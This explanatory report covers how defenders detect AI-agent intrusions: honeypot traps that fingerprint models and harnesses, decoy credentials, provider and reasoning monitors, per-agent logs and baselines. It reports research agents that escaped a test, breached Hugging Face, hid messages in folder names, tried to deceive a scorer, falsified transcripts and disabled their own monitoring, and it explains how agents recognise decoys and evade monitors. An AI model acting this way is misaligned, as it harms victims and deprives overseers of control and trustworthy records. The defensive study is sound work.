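Security vendors soon published their own analyses. Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules it already sold, though it did not claim complete coverage. Customers can use this analysis to check whether they have switched those rules on. The matches also support the view that the agents used familiar techniques, but they do not show that Elastic's product would have stopped the attack or even raised a useful alarm.

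One difficulty is that a large collection of rules will match almost anything. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 rules, and each has a 0.5% chance of fitting some step in a piece of ordinary maintenance. The chance that at least one rule fits that step is

1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

So an analyst who knew in advance which step to look for could find a matching rule for nearly every step of a harmless software update. These numbers are invented, and Elastic's rules describe suspicious behaviour more precisely than the ones in this example. But a list of matches is still of little use unless somebody also counts how often the same rules match harmless work.

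A rule that matches an attack step on paper also needs telemetry to work. A rule about programs that read cloud credentials can't raise an alarm if no recording software runs inside the workers' containers. And a rule that matches one step may produce a low-severity alarm that waits in a queue. Hugging Face already had signals from several tools, but according to both summaries it lacked a severity rating high enough to wake someone. More matching rules would not necessarily have changed that.

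OpenAI similarly says that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may well be true, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for, and the report does not give the number of false pages it would have produced in those weeks.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack based on 17,613 actions, makes a real test of detectors possible. Hatagale suggests that companies replay the intrusion against their own detectors and note which action first triggers each one. The intruders had taken 4,914 actions by the end of Friday and 12,591 by the end of Saturday, according to noze's daily totals. A detector that first raised an alarm near action 12,600 would have been too late to keep them from becoming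 administrators. Hatagale also proposes checking whether the same detector raises an alarm when it processes a legitimate dataset.

Outsiders can do only part of this. The replay shows representative commands with the real credentials and machine names removed, and many of the early actions would have left nothing in Hugging Face's telemetry. More importantly, it contains only the attack. To measure precision, a tester would also need several ordinary weeks of telemetry from the same workers, including failed uploads, deployments and odd but legitimate datasets. Only Hugging Face has that telemetry, but it could run the test itself and publish the result without releasing the data.

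## Can a defender tell that the intruder is an AI agent?

A defender can sometimes tell that an intruder is an AI agent, mainly when the intruder uses a decoy service built to detect agents. Ordinary logs are seldom enough to tell. A company can record the network requests that reach its systems and the commands that run on them, but not the agent's prompts, its reasoning or what it does on the attacker's own machine. The Cloud Security Alliance lists parallel actions, repeated actions and invented details in the logs as signs of an AI-driven attack. Each is a useful hint, but legitimate automation also runs actions in parallel and repeats them.

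### Traps that identify the model and harness

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) get better evidence by having the intruder provide it. They built honeypot services, which they call shibboleth traps, that offer intruders something they want in exchange for information that differs between agents. In their threat model, the defender designs the service in advance but can't see the agent's conversation, question the model or change the trap during the attack.

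One trap is a server that offers tools to AI models and appears to hold deployment keys. To open a session, the client must give the name of the model it runs on, in a field that looks like a normal part of the protocol. Many agents answer truthfully, but they often give other names too. One agent running Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names and gave the right one only once. Of the 15 models tested, 13 claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues therefore use the first name the agent gives that is neither a placeholder nor on a list of commonly borrowed names. This was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they used the first name given, without filtering.

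To get the keys, the agent also has to write several short texts, such as an operator's log entry and a plan for undoing a change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. Software breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. It compares f with a similar list Tₘ for each known model m and picks the model with the highest

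cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

Here μ is the average over the sample sessions from known models. Subtracting it removes what their texts have in common, such as the usual vocabulary of a log entry. The cosine is 1 if the remaining differences point in exactly the same direction.

The combined method identifies the model from a valid declared name if there is one, and otherwise from the agent's writing. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on the tool server and on a second trap that imitates a desk for approving changes to a company's systems. The table shows how often each method identified the right model, including when the researchers left one kind of task or one harness out of the training data.

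| Trap and evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server, declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Tool server, writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Tool server, combined | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change desk, declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change desk, writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change desk, combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing contains evidence of which model produced it, but most of the accuracy comes from the declared names. The names also explain why new tasks and harnesses change the combined result so little.

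A new model is harder to identify because comparing writing can only pick the nearest known model. It will name the wrong one until someone adds a few sample sessions from the new model. A declared name can still be right. In a small deployment against real attackers, one trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, though neither the model nor the harness was in the tests.

Harnesses leave different traces, because each one handles a tool's output in its own way before the model reads it. Some shorten anything that looks like a password, to keep secrets out of the conversation. Another trap therefore leaks three fake credentials of different shapes and records which one the agent uses, and in what form:

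| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

OpenCode and Claude Code look the same here, so the trap also holds a request open for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits before giving up, and records whether several requests arrive together or one at a time. With these rules, the trap identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Three of the six misses were sessions of only four to six requests, so an intruder that sends few requests is harder to identify. Because Pasquini and colleagues took the rules from the source code of about 20 harnesses, the trap can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked it before.

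An attacker can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The right model could still be identified from the writing in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. Both figures are higher than those in the table, perhaps because this test covered fewer models and only one task.

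The combined accuracy would have risen to 79% if the defender had ignored declared names for which it had no writing samples. But all three false names belonged to models outside the test set, and an attacker who declared the name of a model in the test set would get past this check. Comparing the declared name with the writing would be safer, although identifying the model from its writing alone worked only about half the time across all 15 models.

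Every session in these tests came from an AI agent, so the 90% measures how well the traps distinguish one model from another, not how well they distinguish agents from people. If a person filled in the forms, the software would name the model whose writing was most similar. An ordinary script would probably never get that far. To calculate a false-positive rate, human testers would have to attack the same traps.

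### Honeypots for AI agents

Earlier honeypots were built for the simpler task of detecting whether an intruder was an AI agent at all. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research ran on the open internet. It looked like a badly protected server, and its responses contained instructions addressed to language models. A script would ignore these instructions, but an agent or a curious person might follow them. To help tell agents from people, the honeypot also measured how quickly the intruder responded.

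Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, defines a potential agent as one that reacted to the honeypot's text and a confirmed agent as one that also passed the timing test. By June 2026, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

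If the text test wrongly flagged only one interaction in a million, it would produce about 17 false suspects, more than the 14 on the list. The three confirmed cases are much stronger evidence.

The count may also be too low, because newer agents recognise such text. Pasquini and colleagues compared their tool server with versions that used embedded instructions to get the model's name. The original server got the right name in 14 of 15 runs, and the versions with embedded instructions got it in none of 30. All the agents recognised the instructions as an attempt to manipulate them, and many concluded that they were in a honeypot. Some still sent a blank or false reply, which would show a defender that something had read the text, but using embedded instructions risks warning the agent.

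Behaviour alone is weaker evidence that an intruder is an AI agent. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarises a case in which a web honeypot received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one suspected agent. The visitor switched between tools, found fake credentials in the page's code and changed its approach partway through, but a skilled person could have done the same.

### How often agents take the bait

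A company can also put decoys inside its own network, where they catch both human intruders and AI agents. A decoy doesn't need a baseline of normal activity, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. An engineer may still open one by mistake, and a scanner that reads every secret will set one off until someone adds an exception. But the security team can list these causes of false alarms in advance, which it can't do for everything unusual that employees might do.

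The recall of decoys depends on how much the intruder explores. Suppose a company adds 5 decoys to a store of 95 real secrets. An intruder who reads 32 of the 100 at random has an 86% chance of reading at least one decoy, but one who reads only 2 has a 10% chance. An intruder who already knows which secret to take will avoid all the decoys.

In a report after the attack on Hugging Face, the Cloud Security Alliance advised companies to use decoys liberally. SANS, whose chief of research at the time co-wrote the report, said these should include fake identities, credentials, package registries and whole clusters. A single use of a fake credential would have been a much stronger signal than the early probes in that attack.

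Experiments support the advice, although decoy vendors ran the largest ones. One such vendor, Tracebit, let ten models attack a test environment on AWS over 951 runs. Its *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports that in 95.9% of cases the decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded. The median warning came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action.

*Perry* (2025) found that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent about 90% of its commands to decoys. The agent stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 with them. Since the agent usually failed even without decoys, this is only weak evidence that the decoys prevented theft.

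Whether an intruder takes a decoy depends heavily on where the decoy is placed. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first put decoys next to a real leaked key, and in both runs the agent used the real key and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, which a smaller model used in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak without adding a decoy also prevented every theft, so the decoy's added benefit was that it revealed the intruder, which let software cut off its access. The tests used small models against one simple target, and in the second test the models knew where to look.

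Ghifiardi also found a new source of false alarms. A legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used that instead and lost its access. So the claim that only intruders touch decoys is less reliable in a company that uses many agents of its own. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, easily reversed responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

### Agents that expect decoys

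The main objection to decoys is that capable agents may learn to recognise them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave some agents information about the known flaws of common honeypots. These agents identified 97% of the honeypots and mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time, while agents without the information identified 19% of the honeypots. Anyone can put the same information in a prompt, so a prepared attacker will probably recognise a common honeypot that a company has installed with its default settings.

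A fake password in a real secrets store has fewer technical flaws to notice, but it can still look wrong. Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* concedes that an agent can search large amounts of data for decoys that don't match their surroundings or haven't been used for six months. A company can rename and refresh its decoys, but this takes ongoing work. Another approach is to make the decoy respond more naturally. *Honeyval* (2026) describes a honeypot in which a language model writes each response from the specification of the application the honeypot imitates.

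Agents don't always avoid a decoy that they recognise. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study in which 21 models examined files and web traffic and marked what they would attack. They chose the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. Models that had called an item a trap in their reasoning still chose it 73% of the time.

But this was a questionnaire, so the models faced no penalty for choosing a trap. They also picked out more of the real weaknesses than people did (77.6% against 44%), so they may just have marked more items overall. An agent told to stay hidden might be more careful.

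A defender can exploit an agent's suspicion as well as its trust. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a fake security report described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Many of the agents had learned to distrust the real targets.

The strongest model, OpenAI's Astra, resisted the traps better than the others. With nine kinds of trap in place, seven models together reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. Astra did so in 8 of its 10 runs, though it took much longer. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, even though admitting this is against its commercial interest. Decoys that work today will probably need regular testing against new models.

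### What the model's provider can see

The company that runs a model can see an attacker's prompts and the model's responses, which the attacker's target can't see. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

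Anthropic could see the prompts but did not immediately recognise the attack. The attackers claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and their software split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A SOC has the same problem with weak signals. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At the campaign's peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

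Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen credentials or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The percentage comes from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. Its account also doesn't include how long the campaign had run before detection, or how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed. This case shows that provider monitoring can catch such attacks, but not how often it does. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, so the 2025 campaign was not the last case Anthropic found.

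Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. No outside company then sees the prompts or can close the account, and the model's developer may not know that the attack took place. If attackers instead rent the same model from a hosting company, that company could still monitor them.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have also taken over exposed AI services and used them to run agents against other targets without the owners' knowledge. The owner of such a service could record the prompts, but would first have to notice the misuse.

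A provider may also see only part of an attack if the attackers divide the work among several models. Even a provider that can read an agent's reasoning may not act on it, as OpenAI's handling of its own agents in July 2026 showed.

### Does the answer change the response?

A defender's first steps in responding to an intrusion should usually be the same whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, because waiting to find out would give the intruder more time. But knowing which it is can help with later decisions.

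Knowing that an intruder is an AI agent affects how far responders should trust the evidence. According to SANS, many response plans assume that intruders pause between phases, tire of failure and leave genuine evidence. In the 2025 campaign, Claude broke the last assumption by claiming to have found credentials that didn't work. If responders recover an agent's notes, they should check them against the company's own logs before concluding that a system listed in them was compromised.

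The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rebuilding machines from known clean copies instead of reconstructing every step of an attack that an agent may have partly invented. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure this way. Rebuilding is expensive, and a team should save the evidence first, but the team then doesn't have to prove that every suspicious file is harmless.

Knowing which model an agent runs on may also help a defender stop it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested decoy secrets containing text meant to trigger a model's safety refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. Text about dangerous biology worked best on the leading Western models, while text about Chinese politics worked best on models from Chinese providers. A company would have to plant the text before an attack, and could choose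 topics less likely to stop its own agents. Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed, which a determined attacker might well use.

A responder who identifies the model also knows which provider to contact. The provider can search its records from the time of the attack for the target's name, close the account and warn other victims. If the fingerprint pointed to the wrong model, the search will probably find nothing and do little harm.

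But the name doesn't identify the person or company behind the agent. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who searched online for agents' odd names and repeated phrases. They say they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of the new sites had not been linked to any company.

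## How can a company tell its own AI agents from an intruder?

A company can most reliably tell its own AI agents from an intruder if it knows which agents it runs, what people asked them to do and what each one did. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because approved agents, like intruders, work in bursts, run shell commands and use real credentials.

### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week in June 2026 in which coding agents on customers' Windows machines set off rules that the security company had written to catch intruders. Measured by the number of machines, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules were for access to credentials. The rule that accounted for the largest share of those hits stops programs from decrypting login data saved in a web browser. A popular add-on for coding agents decrypts this data when it automates a browser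 session. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to block it.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows certificate tool that intruders also use for downloads. Sophos's software blocked the download. The agent tried several variations and then, ten minutes after its first attempt, switched to a second Windows tool that intruders use the same way. Quickly changing methods after a failure is one of the harder traces for an intruder's agent to hide, but this harmless agent left the same trace.

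Sophos says that what looks normal has not changed much yet. It breaks down the hits by type but leaves out machines whose agents triggered no rules, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from its figures.

An approved agent can also do harm. Google Cloud warns that an attacker can plant instructions in the files stored with a project that coding agents follow. Opening the project or running its usual setup command may also start the attacker's code, which then looks like ordinary project automation. The Hacker News (2026) notes that endpoint detection and response (EDR) can miss a hijacked agent because the agent acts inside the user's trusted session. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI reported in October that its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*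 (2026).

### Finding agents that nobody approved

A strange process is easier to judge if the security team already knows which agents are on the machine. Employees often install them without asking, a practice known as shadow AI. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that such tools may multiply, because agents write scripts and set up automations, some of which can create more tools. Their model of the number of unapproved tools, X, in month t is

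Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here δ is the share of tools that disappear each month, φ is the share that can create other tools, and σ is the number each of those creates in a month. A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of tools each of them makes in a month. If σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the total number of tools grows by at least 5% a month and more than doubles in 15 months. If the company finds and retires enough tools to raise δ to 0.15, the total levels off. With ρ at 0.5 and every employee using an agent, it levels off at ten tools per employee. These values are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ.

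To find the agents, they look for six kinds of evidence on a Windows machine: the program's identity, its current activity, its network connections, its installation records, its settings and its history. They sort agents and related software into nine classes, which differ in the evidence they usually leave:

| Class | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Everything except installation records |
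| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Everything except current activity |
| Editors built around AI | Cursor | Everything except current activity |
| Agents inside ordinary editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, settings |
| Software that runs models locally | Ollama | All six |
| AI browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
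| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Current activity, network |
| Supporting software | Servers that offer tools to agents | Current activity, settings |

Home-made agents are the hardest to find. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer or product name, and the machine's history will show only that Python ran.

Behaviour can't fill this gap by itself, because an ordinary program may behave in the same way. One of the test agents was a Python script that contacted Anthropic's model service every five seconds and kept a command shell open. Canale and Soulis also ran the same script against the public index of Python packages, which made it a harmless "behavioural twin" of the agent. Let β(p) be everything a detector can measure about the behaviour of program p, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections. If a is the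 agent and b is its twin, then

β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b)

for any detector f that uses only behaviour. The detector has to flag both or neither. To separate them, it needs to know which service each one contacts.

This is true by definition, so its importance depends on how many ordinary programs are near-twins. A developer's machine has plenty, such as package installers and code editors, which hold encrypted connections open and start shells. Canale and Soulis concede that finer measurements, such as the rhythm at which a model's answer arrives, might still separate real agents from real automation.

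### Twelve agents and nine harmless programs

Their own program, Agent Detector, uses both behaviour and identity to detect agents. Its hourly scan takes about 0.15 seconds and compares the machine's processes, connections, settings and installed software with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It reports an unknown program as a probable agent if the program is connected to a model and has started a shell. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge. It does not read prompts or block anything.

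Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary programming tasks and a script that had merely inherited a setting for an AI service. They ran each test five times and used the majority result. For comparison, they tested a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flags a language runtime, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and a shell running under it. The broader rule flags any program with those two features.

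| Detector | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | – | 0% | – |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 69% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 71% | 83% | 0.77 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. On the laptop's real software, the broader rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop.

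The perfect score is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00, because a detector with a true recall of 73.5% would still find all 12 agents with probability

0.735¹² = 2.5%

So the result is compatible with missing about one agent in four. By the same calculation, the false-positive rate could be as high as 34% even though none of the nine harmless workloads was flagged, and notices that frequent would soon annoy people across the company.

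The intervals also don't account for problems unrelated to sample size. Canale and Soulis corrected the detector twice after seeing its results on these tests. One earlier version flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next missed every agent whose model provider shares its network addresses with other websites. The final score therefore includes cases that the detector failed before they fixed it. The detector also detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, so counting every run separately gives 56 detections out of 60. When run with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run it, the detector found 11 of the 12.

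Timing is a bigger difficulty in practice. Many providers share addresses with unrelated sites, and Agent Detector can recognise a connection to them only while Windows still stores the name that the program looked up. In the tests, Windows kept the name for less than five minutes, and for under a minute with OpenAI. An agent that keeps one connection open for an hour will usually escape an hourly scan. Another test agent connected only when it needed to, and the detector caught it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. Such an agent would face one hourly scan if it worked for an hour, with a 38% chance of being caught. If it worked through eight scans, the chance of being caught at least once would be about 98%.

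The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine, and one that reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't in the catalogue. Canale and Soulis designed it for employees who aren't trying to hide, and a user with administrator rights could switch it off.

It would be of little use against most outside attackers, whose agents can run on machines outside the company and send only commands into it, as they did at Hugging Face. It would help investigators rule out an employee's own agent as the source of suspicious activity. If the team knows that an employee's machine has no agent on it, a burst of agent-like activity from that machine is much more suspicious.

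### Rules for what AI tools start

For agents that the company does know about, EDR records which process started which. A coding agent may start a shell that starts a download program, and a rule can still connect the download to the agent. Elastic offers several rules of this kind:

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files | An AI tool opening files that may contain secrets |
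| GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain | An AI tool contacting an unfamiliar site |
| Persistence via GenAI Tool | An AI tool arranging for a program to keep starting by itself |
| GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass | Someone starting an agent with its approval prompts switched off |
| Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File | Another program changing an AI tool's settings |
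| Elastic Defend Alert from GenAI Utility or Descendant | Any other endpoint alarm that leads back to an AI tool |

Elastic advises against trusting everything an approved tool starts. A team can exclude noisy routine work, such as repeated package installations on a build machine, but it should keep the rules for stolen credentials and unusual destinations. An exclusion for the whole tool would also cover anyone who hijacked it. Elastic suggests using connections to well-known model services only as background information, since they are normal on a developer's machine.

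These rules can find risky activity without showing who is responsible for it. Elastic describes a case from 23 July 2026 in which Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with its approval prompts off. Its shells logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and fetched spending figures. They opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, then installed a background job to keep it running. The rule for persistence and rules for unusual network connections raised alarms.

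Elastic's analysts could not tell from the telemetry whether this was an intruder with a way into the laptop or a developer who wanted to check a dashboard from home. Another rule records every process that an AI tool starts, but it also triggers on routine commands. One of these prints Claude Code's own access token, which the tool's documentation describes as expected. Elastic therefore uses that rule only for context and recommends reconstructing the whole session.

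### A record that links actions to requests

The telemetry from the Mac did not include what the developer had asked Claude Code to do. If the company had kept that request and linked the agent's actions to it, an analyst could have ruled out one of the two explanations, or at least known whom to call. A record of a single action by an agent that looks after a billing program might contain the following:

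| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | billing-agent-3, using a credential of its own |
| Owner | A. Novak, billing team |
| Request | Ticket 4182, which A. Novak opened at 09:12 |
| Task | Find out why Tuesday's invoices failed |
| Tool call | GetSecretValue, billing database password |
| Time and result | 09:14:07, allowed |
| Text read since the request | Ticket 4182, billing error log |

Reading the billing password fits this task, but reading the payroll password would not, even if the agent had permission to read it and did so every week for other tasks.

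Each agent needs its own credential because agents that log in as the same user can't be told apart in a server's log. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the Artifactory package server. OpenAI says it removed that credential from new research work only in early July, more than a week after agents had used it to take over the server.

The agent should also be unable to alter the log. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the test's scorer to read those transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In some, the command shown was not the one that had run. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors use, but METR did not set out to check OpenAI's report. A company can reduce the risk by having the service that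 receives each call write the log entry, and by storing the log where the agent's credentials do not work.

The team can then compare the agent's log with independent telemetry. Suppose the agent's harness logs every call, CloudTrail logs every secret read, and the tasks of the day required 40 reads:

| What happened | Reads in CloudTrail | Reads in the agent's log | Reads that a request explains |
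|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| An intruder used the agent's stolen credential | 72 | 40 | 40 |
| An attacker hijacked the agent | 72 | 72 | 40 |

The check reveals the stolen credential by finding 32 reads that the agent never made. It needs no baseline, so it works on the agent's first day. A hijacked agent passes the check because it did make all 72 reads, and can be detected only by checking whether the reads link to a request. The same is true of an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative.

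Deciding whether a request explains an action is harder than counting. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that an agent can do harm through a combination of individually permitted actions. For instance, an agent that is allowed to fetch a customer list and send email could do harm by emailing the list. Chu also describes attacks in which a document that an agent reads corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later. The record should therefore include what the agent read and saved, or an investigator may find the harmful action but not its cause.

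All this works only if the company runs the agent through software that keeps such records. Canale and Soulis note that proposals for agent identities and activity logs generally rely on cooperation, and an employee's home-made script won't have such an identity or keep such logs. A company therefore needs a way to find unapproved agents as well as good records for the approved ones.

### One baseline per agent

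If each agent has its own identity, a detector can also learn a separate baseline for each one. This should work well for an agent with one repetitive job. For example, if an agent sorts invoices every night with the same three tools, its first attempt to read a password should trigger an alarm.

The method breaks down when the tasks vary. Suppose a maintenance agent reads 2 secrets in an ordinary task but 60 when it moves programs to a new account, which is one task in 20. Its average is 4.9 reads per task, with a standard deviation of 12.6. An attacker hijacks the agent during an ordinary task and has it read 32 more secrets:

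harmless move: z = (60 − 4.9) / 12.6 = 4.4

theft: z = (34 − 4.9) / 12.6 = 2.3

At a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm for the harmless move and misses the theft. The occasional large task widens the range the detector treats as normal enough to include the theft, but such tasks are still rare enough that the detector flags them.

A separate baseline for each type of task would fix this example, because 34 reads would be highly unusual for an ordinary task. The task label has to come from the original request, since a hijacked agent could choose a label that makes its activity look normal. But people use general-purpose agents for work they haven't automated before, and a new type of task has no history. Splitting the history by task also leaves less data for each baseline. A new version of the model may also change the agent's behavior overnight, which would make every baseline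 out of date.

For such agents, fixed limits are probably more useful than learned ones. For example, a rule could allow the maintenance agent to read only the secrets named in its request. This rule doesn't depend on past behaviour, but somebody has to write the request carefully.

### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

A company may be able to read the reasoning that its own agent writes before acting, but it can almost never read an intruder's. A second model can check this reasoning along with the agent's tool calls and raise an alarm if the agent plans something forbidden. A company that rents its model may get only part of the reasoning.

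An agent's reasoning can explain an action that looks ordinary in other telemetry. OpenAI's agents passed messages through the names of folders on a package server, where creating a folder is unremarkable. One agent's reasoning, which METR quotes, included the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and a monitor would not have needed a baseline of normal activity to flag them.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents, not in research work such as the test in which the attack began. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. OpenAI says the monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the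 most serious cases.

OpenAI says this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because OpenAI found the agents' reasoning highly explicit, even about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer.

But OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page. The agents had been on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, and the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face early on 11 July. A page "more than a day" before the breach could have come within minutes of the agents' escape or more than two days after it.

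Hindsight may also have helped. OpenAI says it improved how its reviews of past runs detect this kind of behaviour once it knew what the agents had done. If it tuned the live monitor in the same way, success on the July records is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. METR did not investigate OpenAI's planned fixes, so no outside party has checked the claim.

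The number of false pages matters just as much. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. If the monitor had wrongly paged someone for one in 1,000 harmless runs, 20,000 such runs would have produced 20 false pages. These agents were also supposed to be writing attacks, so their reasoning would have contained many phrases that would be alarming in other settings. Staff had let a run of the same test continue after the alarm on 27 June. A page about the agents' reasoning might have been more persuasive, but OpenAI claims only that the page would have been sent.

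Reasoning may also become less informative. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer that they believed was reading their transcripts, and future agents might do the same to a monitor. OpenAI also uses a separate model to review tool calls that need special permissions before they run, a safeguard that depends less on candid reasoning. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Those runs came from the same incident, so the result has the same weakness as the claim about paging. A better test would fix the monitor's settings in advance, run it for several ordinary weeks with some planted misbehaviour, and count both misses and false pages.

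## How quickly must an alarm lead to action?

An alarm must lead to action before the intruder spreads or takes data, which often means within half an hour and sometimes within five minutes. Few teams can read an alarm, find the right person and agree on a response that quickly. Software can contain an intrusion faster by cutting off a machine or account, but it will sometimes cut off a harmless one.

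### Breakout time and dwell time

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which means the average fell by about 40%, from roughly 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of gaining access.

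The average covers financially motivated criminals whose intrusions CrowdStrike observed. It excludes intrusions stopped before they spread and those where the intruder didn't need to spread. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) notes that an intruder with a stolen identity can often reach sensitive data without lateral movement. One criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

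Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts only targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated, so these figures leave out intrusions that companies handled alone.

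The two measures are compatible, because an intruder can spread in half an hour and then go unnoticed for two weeks. For many of Mandiant's clients, working faster once the response started would have made little difference, because nobody began to respond for days.

Mandiant also reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It therefore advises companies to treat low-impact alarms as critical. But the second group may not use the access immediately, so defenders may have longer than 22 seconds to act. A busy SOC also can't treat every minor alarm as critical unless it automates most of the work of handling them.

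These figures are for 2025, before most of the known agent-run intrusions, which lasted from minutes to weeks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many incidents at American government bodies and infrastructure operators in which attackers used agents. The attackers used the same techniques as before but worked faster and attacked more targets, so the 2025 average may already overstate how long defenders have to respond.

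### Where an hour goes

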